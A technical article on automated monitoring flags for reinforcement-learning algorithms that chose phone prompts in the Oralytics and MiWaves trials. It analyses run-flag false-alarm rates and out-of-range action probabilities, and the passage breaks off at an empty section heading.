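# Automated monitoring flags for reinforcement-learning algorithms in clinical trials

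## How a learning algorithm runs inside a clinical trial

An automated monitoring flag is a check in a trial's software that alerts people when a preset condition holds. The flags described here are for trials in which a reinforcement-learning algorithm chooses the treatment. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program takes actions, records a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. An online algorithm chooses treatments during the trial and uses the incoming data to update its rule for choosing them, whereas an offline algorithm learns its rule from an existing data set.

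Research teams have used online algorithms in trials of phone messages that encourage exercise, weight loss, regular medication and pain management. Clinical trials already have data and safety monitoring boards, which review harm to participants and data quality, and staff who check records against their sources. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* that an algorithm that updates its own treatment rule needs additional monitoring, and they describe the systems they built for two trials, Oralytics and MiWaves. The fullest public record of automated monitoring flags for these algorithms comes from this group, so most of the evidence is the group's own account of those two deployments.

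### The two trials

Both trials tested a phone app that sends prompts, which are messages encouraging a healthy behaviour. Twice a day, at scheduled times called decision points, the algorithm decided whether to send each participant a prompt.

| | Oralytics | MiWaves |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Better tooth-brushing in adults at risk of dental disease | Less cannabis use among people aged 18 to 25 |
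| Participants | 79, from university dental clinics in Los Angeles | 122, recruited across the United States through social media |
| Dates | September 2023 to July 2024 | March to May 2024 |
| Time in the trial | 70 days (140 decision points) | 30 days (60 decision points) |
| Reward | Seconds of good brushing, minus a cost for excessive prompting | Engagement with the app and its prompts, scored 0 to 3 |
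| Policy update | Weekly | Daily |
| Control of the data | Outside parties | The trial's own software teams |

Each trial had a single arm, with no control group, and every participant got the app and the algorithm. The researchers can compare decision points with a prompt against those without one, often within the same person. An engineering fault spoiled the saved data of seven Oralytics participants, which left 72 for analysis.

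The Oralytics developers had less control over their data than the MiWaves developers, and the difference was larger than the table suggests. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) explains that third parties built and maintained both the Oralytics app and the toothbrush's data system, so the algorithm's developers had little control over how the data was processed or stored before it reached them. MiWaves took its data directly from participants' self-reports and app use. The Oralytics developers therefore wrote most of their checks to confirm that usable data had arrived from outside, while the MiWaves developers could check the internal workings of their own pipeline.

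### The software components

The algorithm is one part of a larger system, and all of that system except the phone app ran on cloud computers.

- External systems supply data from outside the trial team. In Oralytics the main one belonged to the toothbrush's data provider: sensors in the brush recorded each session, and the brush passed the recording to a commercial cloud service through its dock.
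- The backend controller is the central coordinator. It collects the brushing data and the records of app use, keeps the list of enrolled participants, hands both to the algorithm, and carries the algorithm's choices to the app.
- The algorithm's own software service turns data into choices and returns them to the controller. It keeps an internal database of everything it used and decided.
- The mobile app shows the prompts and sends back records of how the participant uses it.
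- The monitoring system draws on the controller and the algorithm's service, sends automatic emails and fills a dashboard for staff.

A dependency is any outside component or data source that the algorithm needs to work. Oralytics had several, and a fault in one could affect participants even when the algorithm's own code was correct.

### A participant's day in Oralytics

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithm's daily sequence. Each morning a scheduled job starts the algorithm's service, which requests the list of current participants and their latest brushing and app data from the backend controller. For a participant a few weeks into the trial, the previous day's brushing becomes the reward for the algorithm's choices that day. The service matches each reward to the choice that preceded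 it and the circumstances of that choice, then adds the completed record to its database.

Next the service computes the participant's state, the five numbers it will use to make the choice. They represent whether the decision point is in the morning or the evening, how well the participant has brushed over the past week, how many prompts she has had in that week, whether she opened the app the day before, and a constant. The two weekly figures are weighted averages over the last 14 decision points, with the latest carrying about 11 per cent of the weight and the oldest about 4 per cent.

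The algorithm uses the state and its current policy (its rule for choosing) to compute an action probability, the probability of sending a prompt at that decision point. It then uses this probability to choose at random whether to send one. If the action probability is 0.7, the participant will get no prompt on some days even though sending one was more likely. The service stores the state, the action probability and the choice, and passes the choice to the controller.

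In the last step, the participant opens the app, which fetches the new schedule from the controller and loads the prompts into the phone's notification system. The phone then displays the prompts about an hour before her usual brushing times. If she doesn't open the app, the phone keeps using the last schedule it received. Reusing the old schedule also serves as a fallback method (a procedure fixed before the trial for when something fails).

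MiWaves took fewer steps to reach a decision. Each morning and evening, participants answered questions about sleep, cannabis use and other topics, and the algorithm made its decision once they finished or ran out of time. The state consisted of three binary variables: whether engagement over the past three days was high or low, whether it was morning or evening, and whether the participant had recently used cannabis.

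### How Thompson sampling produces the probability

Both algorithms used a form of Thompson sampling, a method in which the randomness of the choices depends on how uncertain the estimates still are. The algorithm keeps a statistical model of the reward. One part of that model is the advantage, the extra reward expected from sending a prompt rather than none in a given state. The model represents the advantage as a bell curve of plausible values, centred on the best estimate and wider when more uncertainty remains.

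In its classical form, Thompson sampling draws one value at random from this curve and sends the prompt if the value is above zero. The probability of sending is therefore the share of the curve's area above zero. If the centre is m and the standard deviation is s, that share is Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A centre of zero gives 0.5 however wide the curve is. A centre one standard deviation above zero gives 0.84, and two standard deviations give 0.98. A small benefit estimated precisely can thus produce the same probability as a large benefit estimated imprecisely.

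The starting values in Oralytics are an example. Before the trial, the developers set the general benefit of a prompt at 0 seconds of brushing, with a standard deviation of 17, and the additional benefit for someone who had opened the app the day before at 53 seconds, with a standard deviation of 56. At a morning decision point where both weekly averages are zero on their scales, the classical rule would give a participant who had not opened the app a 0.5 probability of being prompted. For a participant who had opened it, the total benefit has a mean of 53 seconds and a standard deviation of about 59, so the probability would be 0.82.

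The trials did not use the classical rule as it stands. They replaced the sharp cut at zero with a smooth S-shaped function:

ρ(x) = 0.2 + 0.6 / [1 + c·exp(−bx)]^k

Here x is a possible value of the advantage, and the constants b, c and k set the shape and position of ρ. The action probability is the average of ρ(x) over the bell curve. The smoothing makes a repeat of the trial more likely to produce similar probabilities. The limits of 0.2 and 0.8, called the probability bounds, hold however strong the evidence becomes, so even a participant for whom prompts plainly work will go without one at a fifth or more of her decision points.

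### The weekly policy update

Every Sunday morning, a second scheduled job, called the policy update, recalculates the bell curve from the full history of states, choices and rewards. The algorithm then uses the new version, unchanged, for every participant's prompts until the following Sunday.

Oralytics used a single model for all participants, trained on their pooled data, because each person's data were noisy. The developers' starting value for the random variation in a single brushing session corresponds to a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, so 140 sessions are too few to learn much about one person. They later tested the decision to pool by rerunning the trial 500 times in a simulation fitted to its data. Participants averaged 69.7 seconds of brushing with the pooled algorithm and 69.4 with a separate model for each person. That gain is small, and pooling makes the system harder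 to monitor because one participant's corrupted record can shift the probabilities for all the others. MiWaves pooled its data only partly, combining a core model common to all participants with an adjustment for each individual.

The update also uses the stored action probabilities. In the Oralytics model the expected reward is

f(s)ᵀα₀ + π·f(s)ᵀα₁ + (a − π)·f(s)ᵀβ

where f(s) is the participant's state, π is the action probability, a is 1 if the algorithm sent a prompt and 0 if it did not, and α₀, α₁ and β are the quantities to estimate. The advantage is f(s)ᵀβ, and it enters multiplied by a − π. If the database holds the wrong π, the algorithm learns from a distorted record.

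### Why later analysis needs every probability

Because the algorithm sends more prompts in some states than in others, a plain comparison of prompted and unprompted decision points is misleading. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 decision points belong to people who brush well and 100 to people who brush badly. The good brushers brush for 100 seconds without a prompt and 110 with one, and the poor brushers for 40 and 50, so a prompt adds 10 seconds for everybody. The algorithm sends a prompt with probability 0.8 to the good brushers and 0.2 to the poor ones. The prompted decision points are then 80 good and 20 poor, with an average of 98 seconds, and the unprompted ones are 20 good and 80 poor, with an average of 52. The plain comparison therefore gives an effect of 46 seconds, when the true effect is 10.

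Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by weighting each observation by one divided by the probability of the choice the algorithm made. A choice with probability 0.8 gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and a choice with probability 0.2 gets 1/0.2, or 5. Among the good brushers, 80 prompted decision points weighted at 1.25 count as 100, and so do 20 unprompted ones weighted at 5. Among the poor brushers, 20 prompted points and 80 unprompted ones also count as 100 each. The weighted averages are 80 seconds with a prompt and 70 without, and the 10-second difference is the prompt's true effect.

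The calculation requires the probability that was in force at each decision point. If that probability is missing, the observation can't be weighted, and if it is wrong, the weight is wrong too. For example, if the stored probability of a prompt is 0.5 but the true one was 0.8, the weight comes out as 2, when it should be 1.25 if a prompt was sent and 5 if not. The bounds on the probabilities also limit the weights. A prompt sent with probability 0.01 would have a weight of 100, so one unusual evening of brushing could swing the result, whereas bounds of 0.2 and 0.8 keep every weight at 5 or below.

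In *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) warn that researchers may not be able to recompute lost probabilities after a trial. A bug or an operating-system update may force a code change during the trial, and the old code may then no longer reproduce the old numbers. Oralytics saved the probabilities themselves, along with the states, choices, rewards, random seeds and code versions.

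### Algorithm fidelity

The same paper introduced the term algorithm fidelity for the algorithm's responsibility to safeguard participants and to preserve the scientific use of the trial's data. In practice, the term covers failures that the algorithm itself causes or controls, which its developers therefore have to watch for. The failures that affect participants are mainly sending too many prompts or too few. Too many become a burden, and people stop noticing them or drop out, while too few withhold the benefit that the trial set out to deliver. The obvious data failure is a probability or a state that is never saved to the database.

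Participant adherence is whether people keep the phone charged, update the app and take the steps that let the sensors send data. System fidelity is whether all the components work together, from the toothbrush to the notification on the screen. Algorithm fidelity is one part of system fidelity. In Trella and colleagues' examples, an app crash belongs on the clinical staff's dashboard, while a failure to save the state the algorithm used to make a choice is a problem of algorithm fidelity.

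The distinction is based on the cause of a failure, but a participant who gets no prompts for a week is equally badly served whichever component broke. It helps in deciding who should be emailed about a failure, but is less useful for deciding what to monitor, since the algorithm's developers must also know when a dependency has failed.

### Why a changing model needs its own checks

A team that uses a fixed prediction model can do most of its checking before the trial. It can measure the model's accuracy on cases with known answers, have people inspect the training, and record one version number for the whole trial. A team that uses an online algorithm can do much less of this. In the Oralytics trial, which ran for about forty weeks, the algorithm produced a new policy nearly every Sunday, and nobody had tested that policy before it started choosing treatments. Such a policy also has no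 simple accuracy score, because once the algorithm has sent a prompt, nobody can observe how the participant would have brushed without it. The team cannot properly evaluate the algorithm's choices until the trial is over.

One error can also lead to more. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which past data shape the algorithm's choices, the choices shape what people do, and that behaviour becomes the next batch of data. An online algorithm may keep making poor choices after a faulty input is corrected, because the bad records remain in the history it learns from, whereas a fixed model makes poor predictions only while the fault lasts.

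The rules of a registered trial limit how a team can respond to problems with the algorithm once the trial has begun. The research group's earlier guidelines, *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, call design decisions a "one-way door", because changing the protocol of a preregistered trial, including its online algorithm, would jeopardize the trial's validity. Engineers may repair a broken connection, but they may not redesign the learning rule in the third month because its choices look odd. The team therefore has to put most of the safeguards in place before the first participant enrols, by deciding which conditions to watch for and how to respond to them.

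Those conditions call for three kinds of check, and what an alert proves depends on which kind produced it.

The code detects some software errors as they happen. If the service requests brushing data and gets no answer, or one it cannot read, the code sends an email. Chance in the algorithm's draws does not explain the error, because the request did fail. The cause is still unknown, though, and may lie several components away.

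One alert checks for values that should be impossible. The function that produces the action probability can only return numbers from 0.2 to 0.8, so a stored value of 0.93 means that something went wrong when the probability was calculated or saved. A single such value triggers the alert, and an algorithm working as designed will never trigger it.

Some patterns are possible but suspicious. For example, a participant might get no prompt for seven days because the algorithm is broken, or because every random draw came out as "no prompt". An alert for such a pattern can be a false alarm, raised by chance while the algorithm is working as designed.

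In the Oralytics data, one pattern that looked like learning could have arisen by chance. For one state (a morning decision point, poor recent brushing, prompts at 45 per cent of recent decision points, app unopened the day before), the estimated advantage of a prompt rose from update to update, as if the algorithm were learning that prompts help there. Trella and colleagues then simulated the trial 500 times with no benefit from prompts in that state, and the simulated estimates behaved in much the same way. For some other states, the real estimates did differ from the simulated ones. The researchers needed to know what chance alone would produce before they could tell whether a rising estimate reflected learning, and a flag for a suspicious pattern needs the same comparison before anyone can interpret an alert.

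## Long runs of no treatment or constant treatment

A run flag counts the prompts the algorithm assigned over a recent period and alerts staff when the count is extreme. Oralytics and MiWaves both had run flags, with different thresholds. Neither trial reported a run-flag alert, although chance alone should have produced several in MiWaves.

### The rules in the two trials

Trella and colleagues list six rules of this kind. In their codes, R stands for red, the most serious of three severity tiers.

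| Trial | Code | Condition for an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | R1 | The algorithm assigned a participant no prompt at all 14 decision points of the last 7 days |
| Oralytics | R2 | The algorithm assigned a participant a prompt at all 14 decision points of the last 7 days |
| MiWaves | R1 | At one decision point, more than 80% of active participants did not get a prompt |
| MiWaves | R2 | At one decision point, more than 80% of active participants got a prompt |
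| MiWaves | R3 | A participant got a prompt at more than 80% of decision points in the last 7 days |
| MiWaves | R4 | A participant got no prompt at more than 80% of decision points in the last 7 days |

In MiWaves, a single participant triggered a flag if at least 12 of 14 decision points had the same result, either treatment or no treatment, because the threshold was 80 per cent (11.2 of 14). Under the group rules, participants are active if they have started the trial but not yet completed 30 days.

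The wording leaves the timing of the checks unclear. After a participant's first decision point, her share of prompts is either 0 or 100 per cent, so a MiWaves check that began at once would have flagged everybody on the first day. The software presumably waited for a full week of data. For the group rules, nobody can know the final share for a decision point until the last check-in period closes, because participants finish their check-ins at different hours.

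In MiWaves, the software ran the checks and would have emailed staff and developers if a check had failed. In Oralytics, staff checked each participant's prompt count on a dashboard every day against an upper and a lower threshold, and contacted the engineers if it fell outside them. Trella and colleagues described this routine while the trial was still running, but they also listed the count among the checks in the code. In a later article, Trella and colleagues reported that staff made the check by hand because the developers had too little time to automate it. The later account is probably the accurate one, since it gives the reason.

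### What a long run does to a participant and to the data

Constant prompting can burden participants and lead to habituation and dropout, so the Oralytics developers tried to limit it through the reward. They subtracted one penalty for a prompt sent when the weighted average of recent prompts was high, and another when the participant had received many recent prompts and had been brushing well. These penalties discourage frequent prompting but do not cap it.

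A participant who gets no prompts for a week misses the intended benefit for a tenth of their time in Oralytics, or almost a quarter of their time in MiWaves. Trella and colleagues point out that staff can recognize an excess over a week only when the week ends, which is too late to undo it.

The looser MiWaves threshold detects a fault sooner. Suppose a fault stops all prompts for a participant whose action probability had been 0.5. The MiWaves rule triggers once the last 14 decision points contain no more than two prompts, which has a 50% chance of happening within nine decision points (four and a half days) of the fault. The Oralytics rule requires 14 decision points in a row without a prompt, and half the time it triggers only after 14 decision points have passed since the fault began. If the same fault affects every participant, the MiWaves group rule can detect it after a single decision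 point.

A long run also affects the later analysis, and the effect depends on what caused the run. If the true action probability was 0.5 and the draws came out as "no prompt" 14 times by chance, the stored probabilities are correct and inverse-probability weighting still works. The week contains less information, though, because it has no prompted decision points to compare with the unprompted ones. If a fault made a prompt impossible while the database recorded 0.5, the weights are wrong, and the analyst needs to know which decision points to exclude.

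### How often chance sets off the participant rules

The trial papers give no false-alarm rates, so the rates below are new calculations from the published rules. They assume that a participant's action probability stays constant and that the draws are independent.

At an action probability of 0.5, a week has 2¹⁴, or 16,384, equally likely sequences of prompts and no prompts. Only one has no prompts, so the chance of an Oralytics no-prompt alert is 0.5¹⁴, or about 0.00006. The MiWaves rule flags 106 sequences (91 with exactly 12 prompts, 14 with 13 and one with 14), so the chance of an alert is about 0.0065. Lowering the threshold from 14 to 12 therefore makes a false alarm 106 times as likely.

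The action probability matters even more than the threshold. In the table below, the more likely choice is a prompt if the action probability is above 0.5, and no prompt if it is below. An action probability of 0.2 belongs in the bottom row because the probability of no prompt is then 0.8.

| Probability of the more likely choice | Oralytics: 14 of 14 | MiWaves: 12 or more of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00006 | 0.0065 |
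| 0.6 | 0.0008 | 0.040 |
| 0.7 | 0.007 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.044 | 0.45 |

At an action probability of 0.2, the lowest that either trial allowed, the Oralytics no-prompt rule goes off by chance in about one participant-week in 23. The MiWaves rules raise false alerts much more often, because their threshold of 80 per cent coincides with the highest allowed probability of 0.8. If the algorithm has learned that prompts help a participant and has raised her probability to that limit, she gets 11.2 prompts a week on average, exactly the threshold, and 45 per cent of her weeks end above it. Over four separate weeks, she has a 91 per cent chance of at least one alert even though the algorithm is working as intended.

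### Overlapping weeks

Those rates apply to a single week checked once. Both trials' rules refer to "the last 7 days", which suggests that the window moves forward with every check. An Oralytics participant has ten separate weeks but 127 overlapping windows of 14 consecutive decision points, and a run can start in the middle of a week.

A run of 14 decision points without a prompt can start either at the first decision point or immediately after a prompt. Counting these starts counts each run once, whereas multiplying the weekly rate by 127 would count the same run many times, because neighbouring windows share 13 of their 14 decision points. At a probability of 0.5, the expected number of runs is 0.5¹⁴ × (1 + 126 × 0.5), or about 0.0039 per participant. Checking ten separate weeks gives only 0.0006, so checking at every decision point raises the rate more than sixfold. A daily check gives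 a rate somewhere in between.

If the probability of sending a prompt stayed at 0.5, the two Oralytics rules together would produce an average of about 0.6 false runs across all 79 participants, so a trial with no alerts would be slightly more likely than not. If the probability stayed at 0.2, the chance that a participant has at least one no-prompt alert in 70 days would rise from 36 per cent when each week is checked separately to about 73 per cent with a moving window.

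The effect in MiWaves is large even at 0.5. Each participant has 47 windows in 60 decision points. Joseph Naus's standard approximation for moving windows gives about a 10 per cent chance that at least one window contains 12 or more prompts, and the same chance that at least one contains 12 or more decision points without a prompt. Nearly a fifth of participants would therefore trigger one rule or the other while the algorithm worked as designed.

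### Small numbers of active participants

How often the MiWaves group rules trigger an alert depends on the number of active participants. With one, either 0 or 100 per cent get a prompt, so one of the two rules triggers an alert at every decision point. With two, one of the rules triggers an alert half the time. The next table gives the chance of an alert from either group rule at a single decision point.

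| Active participants | Everyone's action probability is 0.5 | Everyone's action probability is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.38 |
| 25 | 0.0009 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.000006 | 0.44 |

A large group almost eliminates false alarms when the probabilities are near 0.5, but it doesn't help when they are near 0.8, because the expected share is then 80 per cent whatever the group's size, and the actual share exceeds that almost half the time.

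Trials often have periods with few participants. Oralytics recruited about five people every two weeks, according to Trella and colleagues, so with each person staying ten weeks, it would have had about 25 active participants once recruitment was steady. Oralytics had no group rule, but if it had used the MiWaves rules, the first five participants would have set off between one and two false alarms in their first two weeks, even at a treatment probability of 0.5. With 25 active participants, a false alarm would have taken about a year and a half to occur. A rule that stays off until a minimum number of people are active, or adjusts its threshold to the size of the group, would avoid most of the early false alarms.

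### The missing alerts in MiWaves

Neither trial had any run alerts. Trella and colleagues write that such issues "were never detected". This is unsurprising for Oralytics if the action probabilities mostly stayed away from their limits. If the staff's daily check was reliable, the absence of alerts also means that few participants can have spent the whole trial at 0.2 or 0.8.

The MiWaves record is harder to explain. Its 122 participants each had four full weeks, for a total of 488 participant-weeks. At a constant probability of 0.5, the two participant rules together have a weekly false-alarm rate of 0.013, so they should have produced about six alerts even if the software checked each week only once. The chance of no alerts is about 0.002. With a moving window, more than 20 participants should have set off an alert.

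No other constant probability would give fewer alerts, but a probability that changes during the day could. Suppose that every participant had a probability of 0.8 in the morning and 0.2 in the evening. A week of 12 or more prompts would then require at least five prompts in seven evenings, which would rarely happen, and the expected number of alerts from separate weeks would drop to about one. Time of day was one of the three variables in the MiWaves state, so some swing is possible. A swing from one limit to the other for every participant would require a very strong effect of time of day, and the swing would have to be present from the start.

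MiWaves also sent staff a daily email with the proportion of each participant's last 14 decision points at which it had sent a prompt. With a constant prompt probability of 0.5, the emails for full weeks would have contained about 38 entries in which at least 12 of the 14 decisions were the same. Even the extreme morning-and-evening pattern would have produced six or seven. Someone who read the emails every day would probably have noticed some of these entries.

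The published documents do not explain the gap. *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the learning model, the action selection and the simulations behind the design, but its table of contents has no section on monitoring. d3center, a research centre at the University of Michigan, describes the public MiWaves code as a web service with a database and separate parts for authentication, server logic and the algorithm. Neither this description nor d3center's description of the Oralytics code covers when or how the run checks operated.

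Several explanations remain. The alerts may have gone out, and the team may have dismissed them as chance and counted only confirmed problems as detected. The software may have applied a stricter rule than the published one, or applied it less often. Or the check may not have worked. The first explanation seems the most natural, but nothing in the published record confirms it. Developers of a future trial could rule out a broken check before enrolment by giving a test participant 14 prompts in a row and seeing whether the email arrives. They could also publish every alert, including those they dismissed, so that outsiders can compare the total with the number expected by chance.

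### Chance, learning or a fault

An alert from a run flag has three possible causes, and the participant's experience is the same in each. The draws may have fallen the same way by chance while the probability was moderate. The algorithm may have moved the probability towards a limit as it learned, making a long run likely. Or there may be a fault, meaning that some part of the system did not do what its developers intended.

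Trella and colleagues list several faults that could produce too many or too few prompts. Messages between the algorithm, the controller and the app may fail. Numerical instability may push an action probability outside its permitted range. The algorithm may also fail to register that a participant has started the trial. She would then have no assignments, so a rule that only checks for "no prompt" in the records could miss her.

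The probability that an alert comes from a fault depends on how common false alarms are. Suppose, using an invented rate, that a fault blocks all of a participant's prompts in one participant-week in 1,000. If the participant's action probability is otherwise 0.5, an Oralytics no-prompt alert has a 94 per cent chance of coming from a fault, because such alerts rarely occur by chance. The corresponding MiWaves alert has a 13 per cent chance. If the action probability is 0.2, even the strict Oralytics alert has only a 2 per cent chance of coming from a fault. Engineers would then have to investigate about 50 alerts to find one fault, and may reasonably stop investigating them.

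The stored records can help engineers tell the causes apart. If the action probabilities were close to 0.5 during the run, learning cannot explain the run. The engineers can then repeat each draw from the stored probability and random seed and check whether they get the same choice. A mismatch indicates a fault in the draw or in the record. If the probabilities were close to a limit, the next step is to examine the data that moved them there, since an algorithm that learned from corrupted rewards can produce the same low probabilities as one that correctly learned that prompts don't help.

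Other participants' records are also useful but need careful reading. If twenty people get no prompts on the same morning, that may indicate a shared fault. It could also happen by chance, because Oralytics used one model for everybody and would have given twenty people in the same state the same low probability of a prompt. But if that probability were 0.2 and the draws were independent, all twenty would go without a prompt only about once in 87 mornings.

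### A threshold based on the stored probabilities

None of the six published rules uses the action probabilities, although they are the obvious thing to compare a run with. The comparison is simple for a run without prompts. If π₁, π₂, …, πₙ are the stored action probabilities during the run, the chance of that run is

L = (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × … × (1 − πₙ)

and the flag goes off when L falls below a preset limit. For a run of constant prompts, each factor is π instead of 1 − π.

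If a participant's probability of receiving a prompt is 0.3 every morning and 0.6 every evening, the chance of a week without prompts is 0.7⁷ × 0.4⁷, or about 0.00013, which is low enough to investigate. For a participant whose probability is 0.2 every morning and evening, the chance is 0.044, so chance alone could explain such a week. The Oralytics rule would flag both participants.

This calculation holds even though the algorithm changes its probabilities as data arrive, because each choice is a fresh draw with the probability stored for that decision point, whatever happened before. So for a run that begins at a given decision point, the chance that L ever reaches the limit while the run continues is no greater than the limit itself. Oralytics had 79 participants, each with 140 possible starting points, so a limit of 0.0001 would produce on average at most about 1.1 false alarms for missing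 prompts in the whole trial, and the same for constant prompts. The developers can set this maximum in advance, which they can't do with a fixed count unless they know where the probabilities will settle.

The group rules can use the same idea. The expected number of prompts at a decision point is the sum of the participants' action probabilities, π, and the variance is the sum of π × (1 − π). Suppose 21 of 25 active participants get a prompt, which is 84 per cent and enough for a MiWaves alert. If everyone's probability was 0.8, the expected number was 20 with a standard deviation of 2, so 21 is ordinary. If everyone's probability was 0.5, the expected number was 12.5 with a standard deviation of 2.5, so 21 is more than three standard deviations above it.

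A probability-based flag has its own drawbacks. With a limit of 0.0001, a participant whose probability of a prompt is 0.5 would set it off after 14 decision points without one, the same length as in the Oralytics rule. At a probability of 0.2, it would take 42 decision points, or three weeks. That is reasonable for a flag meant to find faults, but clinical staff may find three weeks without treatment unacceptable even if the software is working correctly. The flag also depends on the stored probabilities being right. If an error has set them all to 0.2, the long runs that follow will look normal.

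A trial would therefore do better with both a fixed count and a probability-based flag. The fixed count would protect participants from too many or too few prompts, with thresholds set where clinical staff consider the number harmful, whatever the cause. The probability-based flag would alert engineers to a possible fault. The published rules use a single count for both purposes, and at 80 per cent it serves neither well, because a participant can get the highest dose the design allows and still set off an alert for a serious failure.

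### Prompts assigned and prompts delivered

All the calculations so far concern prompts that the algorithm assigned. The Oralytics rules refer explicitly to assigned prompts, and the MiWaves participant rules use "received" to mean "get assigned". An assigned prompt may still fail to appear on the phone's screen, and a count of assignments cannot detect that failure.

Early in the Oralytics trial, some participants had blank schedules on their phones even though the algorithm had assigned their prompts correctly. Staff noticed the problem from the dashboard. A rule that checks assignments would not have detected the fault, however long it lasted.

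The two counts can also differ when nothing has broken. An Oralytics phone kept its last schedule until the participant opened the app. If she hadn't opened it for a week, the newest 14 choices were only in the database. Those choices could all be "no prompt" while the phone displayed several prompts, or the reverse. To measure what the participant experienced, staff would have to count the choices in the schedule the phone was using.

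The trials had some of the data for a better rule, which would flag any assigned prompt with no record of a message being sent. The Oralytics dashboard displayed the number of messages scheduled for each participant and the scheduling errors, and the MiWaves database had separate fields for the algorithm's choice, the time the message was sent and the time the participant clicked on it. A missing send record is much more informative than a missing click, which proves little because people ignore messages. The check doesn't depend on chance in the randomization, and staff can find the problem the same day instead of waiting for a week without messages.

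## Action probabilities that are out of range or stuck

A run flag can detect a faulty action probability only through the choices it leads to. Checking the probability itself is faster, because the software stores one at every decision point. In MiWaves, rule R5 triggered a red alert whenever the algorithm returned a probability above 0.8 or below 0.2. Oralytics used the same limits, but its listed alerts did not include such a rule.

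### The function behind the limits

The limits come from the S-shaped function ρ, known as a generalized logistic function. In MiWaves, Ghosh and colleagues set the exponent k to 1 and used

ρ(x) = 0.2 + 0.6 / [1 + 5·exp(−21.053x)]

where x is the advantage in points on the 0-to-3 engagement scale. The 0.2 is the lower limit, and 0.6 is the distance from there to the upper limit. If x is far below zero, the exponential is enormous and the fraction almost disappears. If x is far above zero, the exponential almost disappears and the fraction approaches 0.6.

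The constant 5 (c in the general formula) shifts the curve to the right. At x = 0 the exponential equals 1, so ρ is 0.2 + 0.6/6, or 0.3. A prompt known to have no effect therefore has a probability of 0.3 rather than 0.5. The constant 21.053 (b) sets the steepness, and the developers obtained it by dividing 20 by 0.95, the standard deviation of the reward that their model left unexplained in simulated data. ρ reaches 0.5 when a prompt's effect is only 0.08 of that standard deviation. The developers also tried 10 in place of 20, but 20, which gives a steeper curve, earned more reward in their simulations.

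The action probability averages ρ over the bell curve, so uncertainty moves it towards the middle. The table gives values calculated from the published constants. The last column uses a standard deviation of 0.44, roughly the uncertainty that MiWaves started with at a participant's first decision point.

| Best estimate of the advantage | Known exactly | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 0.44 |
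|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The first MiWaves participants therefore started with a prompt probability near 0.46. If prompts had no effect on them, that probability should have drifted down towards 0.3 as data accumulated, and such a drift would not be a fault.

### Why designers limit the probabilities

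One reason to limit action probabilities is to let the algorithm keep learning. If it stops sending prompts in some state, it can't learn whether they have begun to work there. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) gives this reason for the limits in its algorithm, which sends physical-activity suggestions. The limits stop the algorithm from locking itself into one policy, and they also make it possible to analyze other policies after the study.

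Another reason to limit action probabilities is statistical power, the chance that the later analysis detects a real effect. Trella and colleagues give this reason for the limits in Oralytics. If the reward is equally variable with and without a prompt, the precision of the estimated effect is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the action probability. A trial needs 1.6 times as many decision points at a probability of 0.8, and 25 times as many at 0.99, to match the precision at 0.5.

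Designers also want an algorithm that would behave similarly if the trial were repeated. Limits alone don't achieve this. In simulations for *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022), Trella, Zhang and colleagues calculated the classical Thompson-sampling probability, then raised anything below 0.1 to 0.1 and lowered anything above 0.9 to 0.9. The classical probability depends only on the ratio of m, the best estimate of the advantage, to s, its standard deviation. In a state where prompts have no effect, m shrinks towards zero as data arrive, but s shrinks at the same pace, so their ratio stays random. The classical probability can then end up almost anywhere between 0 and 1, however long the trial runs. With hard limits of 0.2 and 0.8, roughly two in five repeats of the trial would finish at one of the limits in such a state.

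The smooth function avoids this because it depends on the size of m as well as the ratio. As m and s both approach zero, the average of ρ settles at 0.3 in every repeat. In *reBandit* (2024), an earlier paper on the MiWaves algorithm, Ghosh, Guo and colleagues call this property "concentration".

Because of the limits, a participant whose best choice is clear will sometimes get the other one. Someone who always benefits from prompts will miss about 12 of 60 in MiWaves, or 28 of 140 in Oralytics, and someone who never benefits will get as many unhelpful ones. If a prompt is worth 0.3 engagement points, a participant who misses 12 prompts loses 3.6 points out of a possible 180 in MiWaves. That loss seems reasonable when the treatment is a phone message.

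### What an out-of-range value proves

ρ cannot produce a probability outside the limits, so even one such probability is evidence of a fault, such as numerical instability. However, one common form of instability would leave the MiWaves probability inside the limits. Suppose a corrupted estimate makes x equal to −40. The exponential is then e^842, which is too large for standard double-precision arithmetic. Many numerical libraries return infinity in that case. Dividing 0.6 by infinity gives zero, so the resulting probability is exactly 0.2 and R5 doesn't go off.

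Mistakes in the surrounding code are more likely to produce a value that R5 can detect. The average over the bell curve has no simple formula, so the software has to approximate it, for example with a weighted sum. If the weights add up to 0.95 instead of 1, a true probability of 0.205 comes out as 0.195. A programmer might also deploy the classical rule by mistake. That rule gives 0.5 when the best estimate is zero, so R5 would detect the error only after learning had moved a probability past a limit.

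Some wrong values stay within the limits. The limits are equally far from 0.5, so if the software returns the probability of no prompt instead of the probability of a prompt, 0.7 becomes 0.3 and every value is still in range.

Rounding is the only harmless cause of an R5 alert. An average of values very close to the upper limit of 0.8 can come out as 0.8000000000000002. A tolerance of one billionth would prevent such alerts without hiding any fault that matters.

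### Faults that stay within the limits

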